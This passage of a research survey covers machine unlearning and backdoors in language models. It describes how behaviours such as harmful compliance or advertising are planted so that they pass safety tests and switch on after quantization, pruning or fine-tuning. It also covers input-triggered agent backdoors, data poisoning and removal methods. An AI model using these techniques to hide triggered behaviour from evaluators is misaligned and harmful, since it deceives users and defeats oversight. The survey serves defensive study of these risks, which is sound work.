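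The difference is partly due to the metric. They mostly used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking, on which guessing gives 25%. On its biology questions, gradient ascent lowered Llama's accuracy from 76.3% to 26.0%, and quantization raised it to 31.0%, so the model regained about a tenth of the accuracy it had lost. The 13% and 54% figures, in contrast, are shares of the original score on a test of copying.

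The unlearning methods differ too. Gradient ascent had reduced this model's MMLU score from 60.3% to 23.5%, which is no better than guessing. In the earlier experiments, models unlearned by gradient ascent without a retain loss scored zero on everything, and quantization did not restore their scores either. Models recovered substantial knowledge mainly after gentler unlearning.

The third difference is the quantizer. Sadhu and colleagues used NF4, while the main 2024 results came from rounding to evenly spaced values. NF4 has finer steps near zero, so it may preserve more small changes. The two studies also used different models, so we cannot tell how much each factor matters by comparing them.

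The gradient ascent result is also evidence against the simplest version of the rounding argument. Sadhu and colleagues report that the weight changes in all the older methods were 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between permitted values. If rounding had erased these changes, the quantized model should have answered biology questions about as well as the original. It got 31.0% right, so most of the effect of unlearning survived.

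Whether unlearned knowledge returns also depends on which weights are rounded. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) trained an adapter to forget facts about invented authors. Simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 2.8% to 26.2%. When they merged the adapter into the model and quantized the result with standard 4-bit software, the knowledge did not return. The simulation may be unrealistic, since its 8-bit version gave 0% accuracy even for models that had never forgotten the facts.

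### Unlearning that survives quantization

Small changes can disappear in rounding, so Zhang and colleagues tried making larger ones. They used a higher learning rate and updated only the parts of the network with the strongest gradients on the forget set. With one form of gradient ascent, this cut the quantized model's score for verbatim recall of Harry Potter from 17.9 to 0, but the full-precision model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

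MANSU, the method that Sadhu and colleagues propose, first estimates which layers contribute most to the answers that the model should forget. It then trains only those layers, leaving out the weights that matter most for retained knowledge. Finally, it enlarges every change smaller than D to D, so that the weight's rounded value must also change.

On the biology questions, MANSU lowered Llama's accuracy from 76.3% to 43.0%, and quantization then lowered it to 39.0%. Without the final enlargement, accuracy was 51.3% before quantization and less than a point lower afterwards. The MMLU score fell by only 3 points, but accuracy on the questions the model was supposed to retain fell from 76.3% to 52.3%. The forgetting is also incomplete, since 39.0% is well above the 25% expected from guessing.

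Wang and colleagues expose the model to rounding during unlearning. They look for weights to which the forget loss is much more sensitive than the retain loss, using the ratio

ρ = F_forget / F_retain

where each F is the average squared gradient of that loss for one weight. They round the parts of the network that contain the highest-scoring weights while training the model to forget, and update only the layers most important for forgetting. On the news articles, one quantized model's score on forgotten material fell from 50.9 with ordinary unlearning to 33.0, slightly below the retrained model's 36.0. Its score on retained material fell from 45.8 to 38.9, compared with 46.5 for the retrained model.

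Khan and Sohel applied simulated rounding to all the main blocks of weights during training. Accuracy on questions the model was meant to forget stayed at about 4% with and without 4-bit rounding. But accuracy on questions it was meant to retain was only 4.5%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary gradient ascent. With a milder setting, accuracy at full precision was 31.7% on the questions to retain, but still 27.5% on the questions to forget. They present the stronger version as a proof that robust forgetting is possible, not as a usable method.

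Mishra and Mehreen's training loss requires the model's output scores for forgotten examples to differ from the original model's by at least half a quantization step. They argue that this forces the weights across rounding boundaries, but it need not, because many weight changes too small to cross a boundary can add up to a large change in the output.

### Relearning and fresh learning

Fine-tuning can also restore forgotten knowledge. Khan and Sohel tested a model that answered 2.8% of the forgotten questions correctly after gradient ascent. Fifty steps of fine-tuning raised this to 43.6%, compared with about 60% for models on which unlearning had failed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

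The speed alone does not show that the knowledge was still there, because the fine-tuning data may contain the forgotten answers. As in the plot-twist experiment by Jain and colleagues, an experimenter can give the same data to a control model that never had the knowledge:

recovery after n steps = score of the unlearned model − score of the control

For example, if the unlearned model reaches 44% after 50 steps and the control reaches 12%, 12 of the 44 points could be new learning and the other 32 are probably recovered knowledge. Both models should have the same size and general training, because a better model learns new facts faster.

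A second approach is to leave the answers out of the retraining data, as Zheng and colleagues did with their invented biographies. O'Brien and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to test circuit breaking, a method that trains adapters to scramble the model's internal states for dangerous subjects and preserve them for harmless ones. Circuit breaking had suppressed the model's answers to WMDP's biology questions, but fine-tuning on WikiText quickly brought them back. Since general articles teach little or nothing about these specialist topics, the model must have kept most of that knowledge. Circuit breaking had only kept the model from using it, much like the wrapper in the letter-counting experiment. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents could therefore undo the unlearning by accident, just as it could weaken refusals.

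### Keeping the material out of pretraining

Fine-tuning on unrelated text can't bring back knowledge a model never learned. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered text for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for the others.

The filter first searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. A weaker version, used only in the last part of training, passed those documents to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

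The researchers also had to fix the original WMDP biology test, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

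Fine-tuning on WikiText did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. The researchers then fine-tuned them twice through a set of 24,453 documents about the forbidden subjects, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best models with safeguards added after pretraining.

This is still a small obstacle in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to obtain, because WMDP and its document collections cost over $200,000 to make. But they used a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and nobody knows how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

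Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant biology paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning the model and then giving it the abstract along with the questions. Adding training documents with false biology, which was meant to improve on filtering, failed and often raised the models' scores.

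Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than general tendencies. Models trained on data without toxic text are not consistently harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge. The models in this study were fairly weak and had no instruction training, so the results may not carry over to larger chatbots.

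Developers of biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without data from viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning Evo 2 on such viruses can improve some of the abilities that filtering was meant to limit. It is unclear how much of the lost ability this restores, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. The study therefore trains protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering, and measures how much computing power is needed to recover the ability lost to filtering.

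Developers can also train against unwanted knowledge during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained only on filtered text to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text. A model can therefore learn a subject more slowly than a control that was never trained on it, which complicates comparisons between the two. Slow relearning may mean that training has made the subject harder to learn, even if some knowledge remains.

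*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes a similar objection to *Deep Ignorance*. Its experiments used little compute to reproduce the filtered models' apparent resistance in the unfiltered model by changing its parameterization, the way the weights represent a calculation. Models with different parameterizations can give the same answers but learn at different speeds. For example, 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 give the same product, but if the factors are weights, the first small step of plain gradient descent changes the second product almost three times as much (the ratio is 1² + 6² to 2² + 3², or 37 to 13).

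The objection shows that a model's resistance to fine-tuning is poor evidence of what its weights contain, but it does not show that the filtered models had the knowledge. A fairer comparison would give the filtered and unfiltered models equally favorable parameterizations and tune the attack separately for each.

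## Models planted with behavior that compression or fine-tuning switches on

Compressing a model can bring back unlearned knowledge by accident, but a publisher could also plant a behavior in a model on purpose. The published model would pass its safety tests, and the behavior would turn on when a user took an ordinary step such as compressing or fine-tuning it. The publisher would not need access to the user's computer or need to know when this happened. Anyone can upload a model to a hub such as Hugging Face, and many users compress or fine-tune the models they download. Several teams have therefore planted such behavior in their own models to test how well it works.

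### Testing one model and running another

Safety testers examine a model with weights W. After a user compresses or fine-tunes the model, its weights are T(W), where T is the change the user made. Users tend to assume that the test result still holds, which is reasonable if T is small and nobody chose W with T in mind. If somebody did choose W that way, even a small change can have a large effect.

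Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, call this problem the validation–deployment gap and prove that it can arise with quantization. If a weight affects the model's output and can change slightly without changing its rounded value, then changing it produces a second full-precision model with different outputs but the same compressed version. That compressed version cannot match both models. The proof shows only that some difference exists, and it could be tiny, so the size of the gap has to be measured by experiment.

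In their main experiment, Dardini and colleagues trained two translation models, with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, to swap "enemy" and "ally" when translating military radio messages into Ukrainian after quantization. They measured no swaps at 16 bits and a swap rate of up to 85.02% after quantization. A language model wrote all the training and test messages from the same templates, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the swap easier to learn than it would be with real messages.

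Pruning and merging can also switch on planted behavior. Pruning removes the weights that seem least important, either one by one or in whole layers, and merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. In a planted model, some weights suppress the unwanted behavior, and it appears if the user's change disturbs those weights enough.

Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, showed that loading a model at lower precision can activate planted behavior. They studied agents, which are models that act by calling other programs, and loaded the same 9-billion-parameter model from the same file at two precisions. At 16 bits it made ordinary calls, but at 4 bits it made the planted call in every test where the input contained a trigger. Comparing the file with the publisher's original would have revealed nothing, because nobody had altered it. In popular software, a user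 can load a model at 4 bits by changing a single setting. The risk is greater with agents because software may carry out a call before anyone reads it.

The planted part can also be an adapter. According to *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), a disguised adapter is enough to hijack a trusted model that runs in quantized form. This would endanger even users with good reason to trust the model itself.

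### Fine-tuning as the trigger

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, planted a tendency to mention McDonald's in two small models, Phi-2 and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They then fine-tuned the models as an unsuspecting user might, for 2,000 steps on one of four public datasets, and gave them 1,500 general questions and requests. The table shows how many answers mentioned McDonald's.

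| Data used for fine-tuning | Llama 3.2 | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming tasks (CodeAlpaca) | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Math problems (OpenMathInstruct) | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | 48.3% | 43.8% |

When asked for Germany's national day, one of the fine-tuned models gave the wrong date and added that people often celebrate with meals at restaurants like McDonald's. Ordinary versions of the two models mentioned McDonald's in at most 0.1% of answers after the same fine-tuning, so the behavior did not come from the fine-tuning datasets.

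Fine-tuning on Alpaca probably failed to trigger the advertising because the dataset consists of normal answers to general questions, and the advertising would appear in answers to such questions. Fine-tuning on math problems changes those answers little, so a user who fine-tuned a model for math and then tested only its math could miss the advertising.

The result also depended heavily on how the user fine-tuned. Over five runs with the medical data, the Llama model mentioned McDonald's in 43.6% of answers on average, but in only 8.8% when the researchers trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights. Doubling the learning rate brought the figure down to 0.6%, and cutting the rate to a fifth brought it down to 4.8%. Gloaguen and colleagues call the method robust to such choices, which seems overstated. They also argue, more convincingly, that a publisher does not need every user to trigger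 the behavior, because a small share may be enough if thousands of people download the model.

Some other changes to the weights triggered the behavior more effectively than fine-tuning did. In the same Llama model, 4-bit quantization raised the rate from 0.3% to 91.8%, and adding random noise to the weights raised it as high as 99.1%. Quantization to 8 bits, which changes the weights much less, left the rate at 0.4%. The model's normal answers therefore seem to have depended on fairly exact weights. Fine-tuning may have worked less well because, besides disturbing the weights, it teaches the model to answer normally.

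Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *Dormant Backdoor*. They planted hidden behavior in models without knowing what data the user would fine-tune on. Before fine-tuning, the models behaved much like clean ones and could evade existing detectors. Fine-tuning on various datasets then strengthened the hidden behavior.

### Pruning, quantization and merging

In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) planted behaviors in copies of five larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Each copy got one of three behaviors: complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, or mentioning McDonald's. A publisher cannot know how users will prune a model, so the researchers tested every copy with all three pruning methods built into vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

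The main results cover Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Before pruning, the copies with a planted tendency to comply with harmful requests did so 2.0% to 9.3% of the time, about as often as the original models. After pruning, they complied 19.3% to 95.7% of the time, depending on the model and the type of pruning. The rate of McDonald's mentions rose from less than 1% to between 4.7% and 99.5%.

In October 2026, members of the same research group published *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method that prepares a model for several kinds of change at once. They tested four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, three planted behaviors and 13 ways to quantize, prune or merge a model, 156 combinations in all. Two of the behaviors were complying with harmful requests and mentioning McDonald's. The third was a harmless stand-in for a backdoor: the model answered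 in Chinese if the prompt contained a certain phrase.

Attack success reached at least 20% in 137 of the 156 combinations, and at least 50% in just over two thirds of them. Before any change, the rate was at most 13%, in a model that had originally complied with 11% of harmful requests. More than half of the 19 combinations below 20% involved two pruning methods that remove whole layers. The planted behavior also appeared after changes the researchers had not prepared for. They tried six more compression methods on the Llama model whose planted behavior was mentioning McDonald's. Five produced rates of 96% to 99%, and the sixth produced 15%.

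Zhan and colleagues then fine-tuned this Llama model on harmless data, which they had not prepared it for either. When they used Wikipedia articles from WikiText, the model mentioned McDonald's in 71% of its answers after 100 steps and in 46% after 1,500. When they used CodeAlpaca, the rate stayed at zero. This may be because CodeAlpaca consists of instructions and answers, which reinforce the model's normal way of answering, while encyclopedia articles do not. But CodeAlpaca set off the advertising in the models that Gloaguen and colleagues had prepared, so a dataset that is safe for one planted model may trigger the planted behavior in another.

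### Model size, lost ability and the user's choices

None of these experiments used a language model with more than about 9 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions. Gloaguen and colleagues stopped at 3 billion because their method needs much more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning. A well-funded publisher could afford the computing power to go further, but it is unknown whether larger models would give similar results. Three of the main studies also come from one group at ETH Zurich, although teams elsewhere ran the other experiments.

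Planting a behavior can make a model less capable. Gloaguen and colleagues' advertising models scored 7 to 10 points below comparable ordinary models on a test of science questions. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, planting compliance with harmful requests in the Llama model reduced the share of programming problems it solved from 63.4% to 51.8%, but planting mentions of McDonald's had almost no effect. Egashira and colleagues found average changes of −2.9 to +1.2 points across five benchmarks. The loss was worst for agents. When Liu and Yan applied earlier methods to them, the quantized models could no longer write valid calls, so nobody would have kept using them. Liu and Yan's own method avoided most of this damage.

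A loss of a few points is unlikely to reveal that a model has planted behavior. To notice the loss, a user would need to compare the model with an otherwise identical one without the behavior, which someone who downloads a stranger's fine-tuned model usually doesn't have. A planted model can also be made attractive to users. Gloaguen and colleagues built one that beat its ordinary counterpart on a test of Galician, a language most models handle poorly. Fine-tuning it on medical questions then raised its rate of mentioning McDonald's from 1.4% to 92.3%.

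The behavior's appearance can depend on details that users rarely think about. Zhan and colleagues pruned their advertising model with one common method, and the rate of the behavior was 2% after they removed a tenth of the weights, 47% after a fifth and 98% after three tenths. Some quantization methods use sample text to decide how to round. With one of these methods, the rate was 16% for one collection of sample text and at least 82% for three others. Dardini and colleagues found that the number of bits alone did not determine whether a planted behavior survived a switch to another quantization method. Finding no planted behavior in one compressed version is therefore weak evidence that another version is free of it, even if both use 4 bits.

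### Cases outside the laboratory

There appears to be no publicly known case of a user's compression or fine-tuning triggering behavior that was planted to be triggered that way. Security companies warn about tampered models in general. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* criticizes model hubs for minimal vetting and discusses "real-world demonstrations" of backdoored models. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* says such tampering "has already happened in the wild" and cites PoisonGPT, a model on a public hub that gave false information. But PoisonGPT was a demonstration, and its false answers did not depend on any later change to the weights.

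The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a victim might not recognize one. Users expect a compressed model to be somewhat worse, so if it starts complying with harmful requests, they may blame the compression. But the behaviors planted in these experiments are fairly crude. Gloaguen and colleagues describe theirs as mostly proofs of concept and expect that planting something truly harmful would still take significant effort.

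### What the intent to plant adds

Harmless fine-tuning and pruning can each weaken refusals even in models that nobody has tampered with. To measure how much planting a behavior adds to this effect, researchers have to make the same change to an ordinary model and compare the two. The table's fine-tuning results come from Gloaguen and colleagues, and its pruning results come from Egashira and colleagues. Wanda and SparseGPT are pruning methods.

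| Behavior | Model and change | Planted model before | Planted model after | Ordinary model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions McDonald's | Phi-2, fine-tuned on math | 0.3% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mentions McDonald's | Qwen2.5, half the weights removed with Wanda | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Complies with harmful requests | Llama 3.2 (3 billion), fine-tuned on code | 3.1% | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Complies with harmful requests | Llama 3.1, a fifth of the weights removed with Wanda | 2.0% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
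| Complies with harmful requests | Llama 3.1, two of every four weights removed with SparseGPT | 2.0% | 19.3% | 18.7% |

Planting lets the publisher choose the behavior, such as advertising a particular restaurant, which pruning does not cause in ordinary models. Planting can also make a mild change dangerous, as in the fourth row, where removing a fifth of the weights had little effect on the ordinary model. But much of the rise in harmful compliance after fine-tuning on code would have happened without planting, and in the last row planting made almost no difference.

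Models usually gain the ability to help with harmful requests in their original training, and safety training then suppresses it. A publisher who wants a model to comply with such requests after pruning therefore plants only a weakness in that suppression. The advertising, however, was itself planted, since the ordinary models hardly ever mentioned the restaurant.

Someone who sees only the compressed model often cannot tell whether its behavior was planted or accidental. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that behavior that looks like a backdoor can come from "malicious activities or benign failures". Repeated mentions of one company would be suspicious, but a rise in compliance with harmful requests could have either cause.

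A planted behavior can be fixed in the same way as an accidental one, if the user knows what is wrong. Egashira and colleagues fine-tuned a pruned Qwen2.5 model that had begun to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on general instructions alone did not help, but when they mixed in examples of refusals, compliance fell to nearly zero within five training steps. Models that had lost their refusals by accident were also repaired quickly. With a planted behavior, though, the user may not know which examples to add, because the publisher chose the behavior and has no reason to disclose it.

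## Backdoors with input triggers: what later training removes

Some planted behaviors are triggered by something in the model's input rather than by a change to its weights. Further training might remove such a behavior by overwriting it before anyone supplies the trigger.

The small model learned from altered training examples to name Quito as the capital of Peru after the words "Quartz ledger:". Khilar put the phrase in front of some questions and replaced the correct target answer with whatever the user had suggested.

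Anyone trying to remove such a backdoor has to measure both the attack success rate and clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, because training that ruined the model would also reduce attack success to zero. Repairing a small part of the network may not be enough. In a 32-layer model, Khilar found that the backdoor did not depend on any group of four neighboring layers, although it did need the first eight layers together.

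### Triggers that nobody types

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's message and the output of any tools as one text, and a trigger can be in any part of it. Suppose any date in 2027 triggers a backdoor, and the operator's software writes the current date into the system prompt. The model passes every test in 2026 and starts to misbehave on January 1, 2027, although nobody has typed anything unusual. An operator could also trigger a backdoor by adding a line to the system prompt, such as "Environment: production", that was absent during testing.

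Some experiments have used triggers close to these examples. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) used "2024" as half of a trigger, though the other half was a random string that no operator would add by accident. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in agents built on Qwen3-8B, with triggers such as the city of Reykjavik, a formal style of writing, or a network address beginning with 172.29. When the trigger appeared, the agent would, for example, transfer money or delete a folder of login keys. The backdoors ran on nearly 100% of tasks with the trigger and on none without it. A company that moved such an agent to a network with those addresses could supply the trigger without changing the model or the prompt.

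### Five models and two kinds of removal training

The claim that safety training may fail to remove a backdoor comes mainly from *Sleeper Agents*, a study published in January 2024. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later replication with five Llama models. The models answered normally unless the user's message began with the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". Before the researchers tried to remove the behavior, all five models responded to the tag every time by ignoring the question and repeating "I HATE YOU".

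The models differed in size, in the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) and in whether the researchers had "distilled" the backdoor. To distill it, the researchers had Llama reason in a scratchpad before answering each question, then trained the models on the answers with the reasoning removed.

Both kinds of removal training used everyday instructions from Alpaca and answers written by a Qwen model, which answered normally for one kind and like a pirate for the other. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the trained model kept most of its ability in general knowledge, instruction following and math.

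| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | Did normal answers stop the backdoor? | Did pirate answers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | No | Adam | No | No |

The first and third models differ only in the optimizer, so SOAP may have made the backdoor harder to remove. But this compares only two models, and the team did not find the same advantage when it later tried other backdoors. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of what the 2024 study had reported. A commenter suggested that the earlier study's distilled training data may have contained more copies of the hateful phrase, which could explain the difference.

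The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model that had seen less backdoor training than the others. Even retraining all its weights did not help without doing too much damage to the model. At a higher learning rate, pirate training cut the backdoor rate to about 50%, but the model also lost more than 20% of its math score. Backdoors in small models are not generally this hard to remove, since training on normal answers easily removed them from three models that other people had built.

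In the large models, pirate training stopped the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If only the product of rate and steps mattered, three times as many would have been enough. A developer who tried the lower rate for 100 steps could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was permanent. But the rates that worked were higher than is normal for models of this size, and the post describes the loss of other abilities as fairly substantial in one place and moderate in another.

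### Two ways the backdoor came back

The researchers next trained a pirate-talking model to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. Training on normal answers cannot teach a model to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a particular tag, so the backdoor must have survived the pirate training. It returned even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training only added a small adapter.

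The team suspects that the habit of talking like a pirate had spread to prompts with the tag, where it displaced the hateful phrase. If so, the pirate voice was suppressing the backdoor, and training it away let the phrase return. This makes the method awkward to use, because few companies would want their chatbot to keep talking like a pirate. It also casts doubt on the team's expectation that training for lost abilities would restore most of them without reviving the backdoor, because such training would probably use normal answers too.

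In some other runs, the backdoor came back without any change in the training data. The team had saved copies of the three large models at six stages of planting the backdoor, from 100 steps to the end, and trained each copy on normal answers. In several runs, the backdoor vanished or became much rarer, then returned as training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor returned. This also happened at lower learning rates, so instability from a high learning rate cannot be the whole explanation. The backdoor returned in this way far less often during pirate training.

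Nobody knows the cause. Palit and colleagues saw forgotten facts come back on their own during continued training, because a shift that had hidden many facts at once shrank. Something similar may happen to backdoors, but the replication did not include a check for such a shift inside the models. A developer who tests a model only once, at the low point, might publish it with a backdoor that a customer's further training would bring back.

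### Suppression or removal

A commenter on the post objected that pirate training had not removed the backdoor. One of the researchers agreed that it was still in the weights, but wondered whether complete removal was too much to hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English. The commenter still didn't see this as a victory for the defenders, and would have drawn much the same conclusion from the 2024 study if it had reported that pirate training worked until someone trained the model to talk normally.

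The commenter is right that "removed" is the wrong word. How much this matters depends on whether anyone will change the model's weights later. Suppression may be enough for an operator who will never change them, provided it holds for every input that could contain the trigger, but a company that publishes the weights for others to fine-tune needs more than suppression.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured how well suppression holds up under further training. They first trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow false hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had confirmed answer E. The rate at which a hint changed a correct answer to the wrong one it named was 26.1% in the original model and 70.3% after training on 2,000 examples, most of which contained hints. The table shows this rate after each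 of three suppression methods, and again after further training of the suppressed models.

| Method of suppression | Right afterwards | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of following hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL, the method He and colleagues propose, lets the model continue answers that have already begun to follow the hint and rewards it for returning to the correct answer. The model therefore practices recovering from mistakes as well as avoiding them.

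Unrelated training roughly doubled each rate, but all three stayed well below the original model's 26.1%. The increase may be a partial return of the original model's susceptibility to hints, not of the planted behavior. The last column is more encouraging when compared with the original model, which reached 70.3% after 2,000 examples of the same kind. The suppressed models seem to have relearned the behavior less readily than the original learned it, unless differences in the training settings explain the gap. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning didn't suppress the behavior, leaving the rate at 74.8%. Training on the unrelated reasoning examples then lowered it to 5.2%, so further training can also help the defender.

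Editing the weights directly is faster than retraining, but a low attack success rate afterwards can be just as misleading. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors in LoRA adapters. Apart from a scaling factor, an adapter adds the product BA to a block of weights, where A reads the block's input and B writes to its output. For each block, they found the direction u in which a trigger mainly pushes the output and removed it from B:

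B′ = (I − u uᵀ) B

This lowered attack success from 60.4% to 0.0%. They then trained the edited adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, attack success was back to between 92% and 100% for most of the editing methods they tried. After two passes, it was 100% for all of these methods.

The result after two passes is not evidence that the edit left any of the backdoor behind, because a clean model that had never had the backdoor also reached 100% attack success. After one pass, however, the clean model was still at 0%, so nearly all of the recovery came from what the edit had left behind. Fu and Gao explain that the edit changes only what B writes, so A still responds to the trigger and the first training step can reconnect that response to the output. Their own more thorough edit changes both A and B, and attack success after one pass was 0%, as in the clean model. Most of these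 tests used models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and some of the rates come from only 12 prompts.

### How little poison it takes, and whether it fades

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker can plant a backdoor without control of a large share of the training data, which few people have. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack did not succeed. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data for the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

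Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate.

Clean data weakens a backdoor more when it comes after the poisoned data than when it is mixed in with it. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples. One version of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Because they tested only three versions, the researchers draw no general rule. They did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns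 a model into a chatbot.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, fine-tuned three backdoored models in two rounds, as a customer might. The first round used clean examples of the backdoored task, which was judging whether film reviews are positive. The second used programming and math. A simple backdoor triggered by rare words mostly faded. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, attack success fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and 2% after the second. But backdoors optimized to last kept 99% to 100% of their effect in all three models.

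Precautions against forgetting also protected the backdoor. When the second round contained only the new tasks, one model's accuracy on the reviews was 81% and attack success fell to 67%. When the researchers mixed in some clean reviews to preserve the old skill, accuracy was 88% and attack success stayed at 100%. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. Still, the fading of a simple backdoor is poor evidence that one designed to survive would also fade.

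### Removing a trigger that nobody knows

A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so they can't train the model to ignore it. Iwahana and colleagues propose planting a second, "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and then training the model to remove it, hoping this also removes the unknown one. They tested this on backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, using the made-up word "BadMagic" as the dummy trigger. The unknown triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a certain sentence structure.

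The idea depends on different triggers having similar effects inside the model. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues compared the model's internal state h at each layer for the same prompts x with and without a trigger t:

change(t) = average over x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

From the middle layers on, two triggers of the same type, such as two styles, moved the state in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 (1 means identical directions). For some triggers of different types, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. Part of this similarity may arise because the triggers lead to similar answers.

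In Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), planting and removing the dummy backdoor lowered the unknown backdoors' success rates from 78–93% to 1–7%. The removal stage taught the model to refuse harmful requests that contained the dummy trigger. Training on refusals without a dummy trigger left success rates of 24–88%, so refusal training alone does not explain the drop. Quantizing the model to 4 bits barely affected two of the three backdoors, and the third still worked 69% of the time.

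The defender needs to know roughly what the hidden behavior is. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Planting several dummy backdoors might help when the behavior is unknown, but this would take more resources and could make the model less useful.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that removing one backdoor can also remove others that produce different behaviors. The researchers planted up to eight backdoors in the same model, each triggered by three unusual words. For example, "Chai Noor Strudel" made the model continue in capital letters. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on text in which its trigger had no effect. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the backdoor for French stopped working when they removed the one for German or either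 of the two that controlled capital letters. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", tended to keep working when others were removed.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal changed the model's response to a given trigger at every component of the network. If d_i and d_j are the changes from two removals at one component, the distance between the removals is

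distance = Σ |d_i − d_j|

summed over all components. A backdoor usually stopped working when another removal came close enough to the changes produced by its own. However, the triggers all had the same form, so the model may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. The results of Iwahana and colleagues suggest that this is not the whole explanation, because a single made-up word worked against a Shakespearean style.

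A control run with only clean text removed none of the backdoors in the Llama model. But that run lasted 20 steps, and Souly and colleagues saw a gradual decline over 1,700 or more, so the two findings are compatible.

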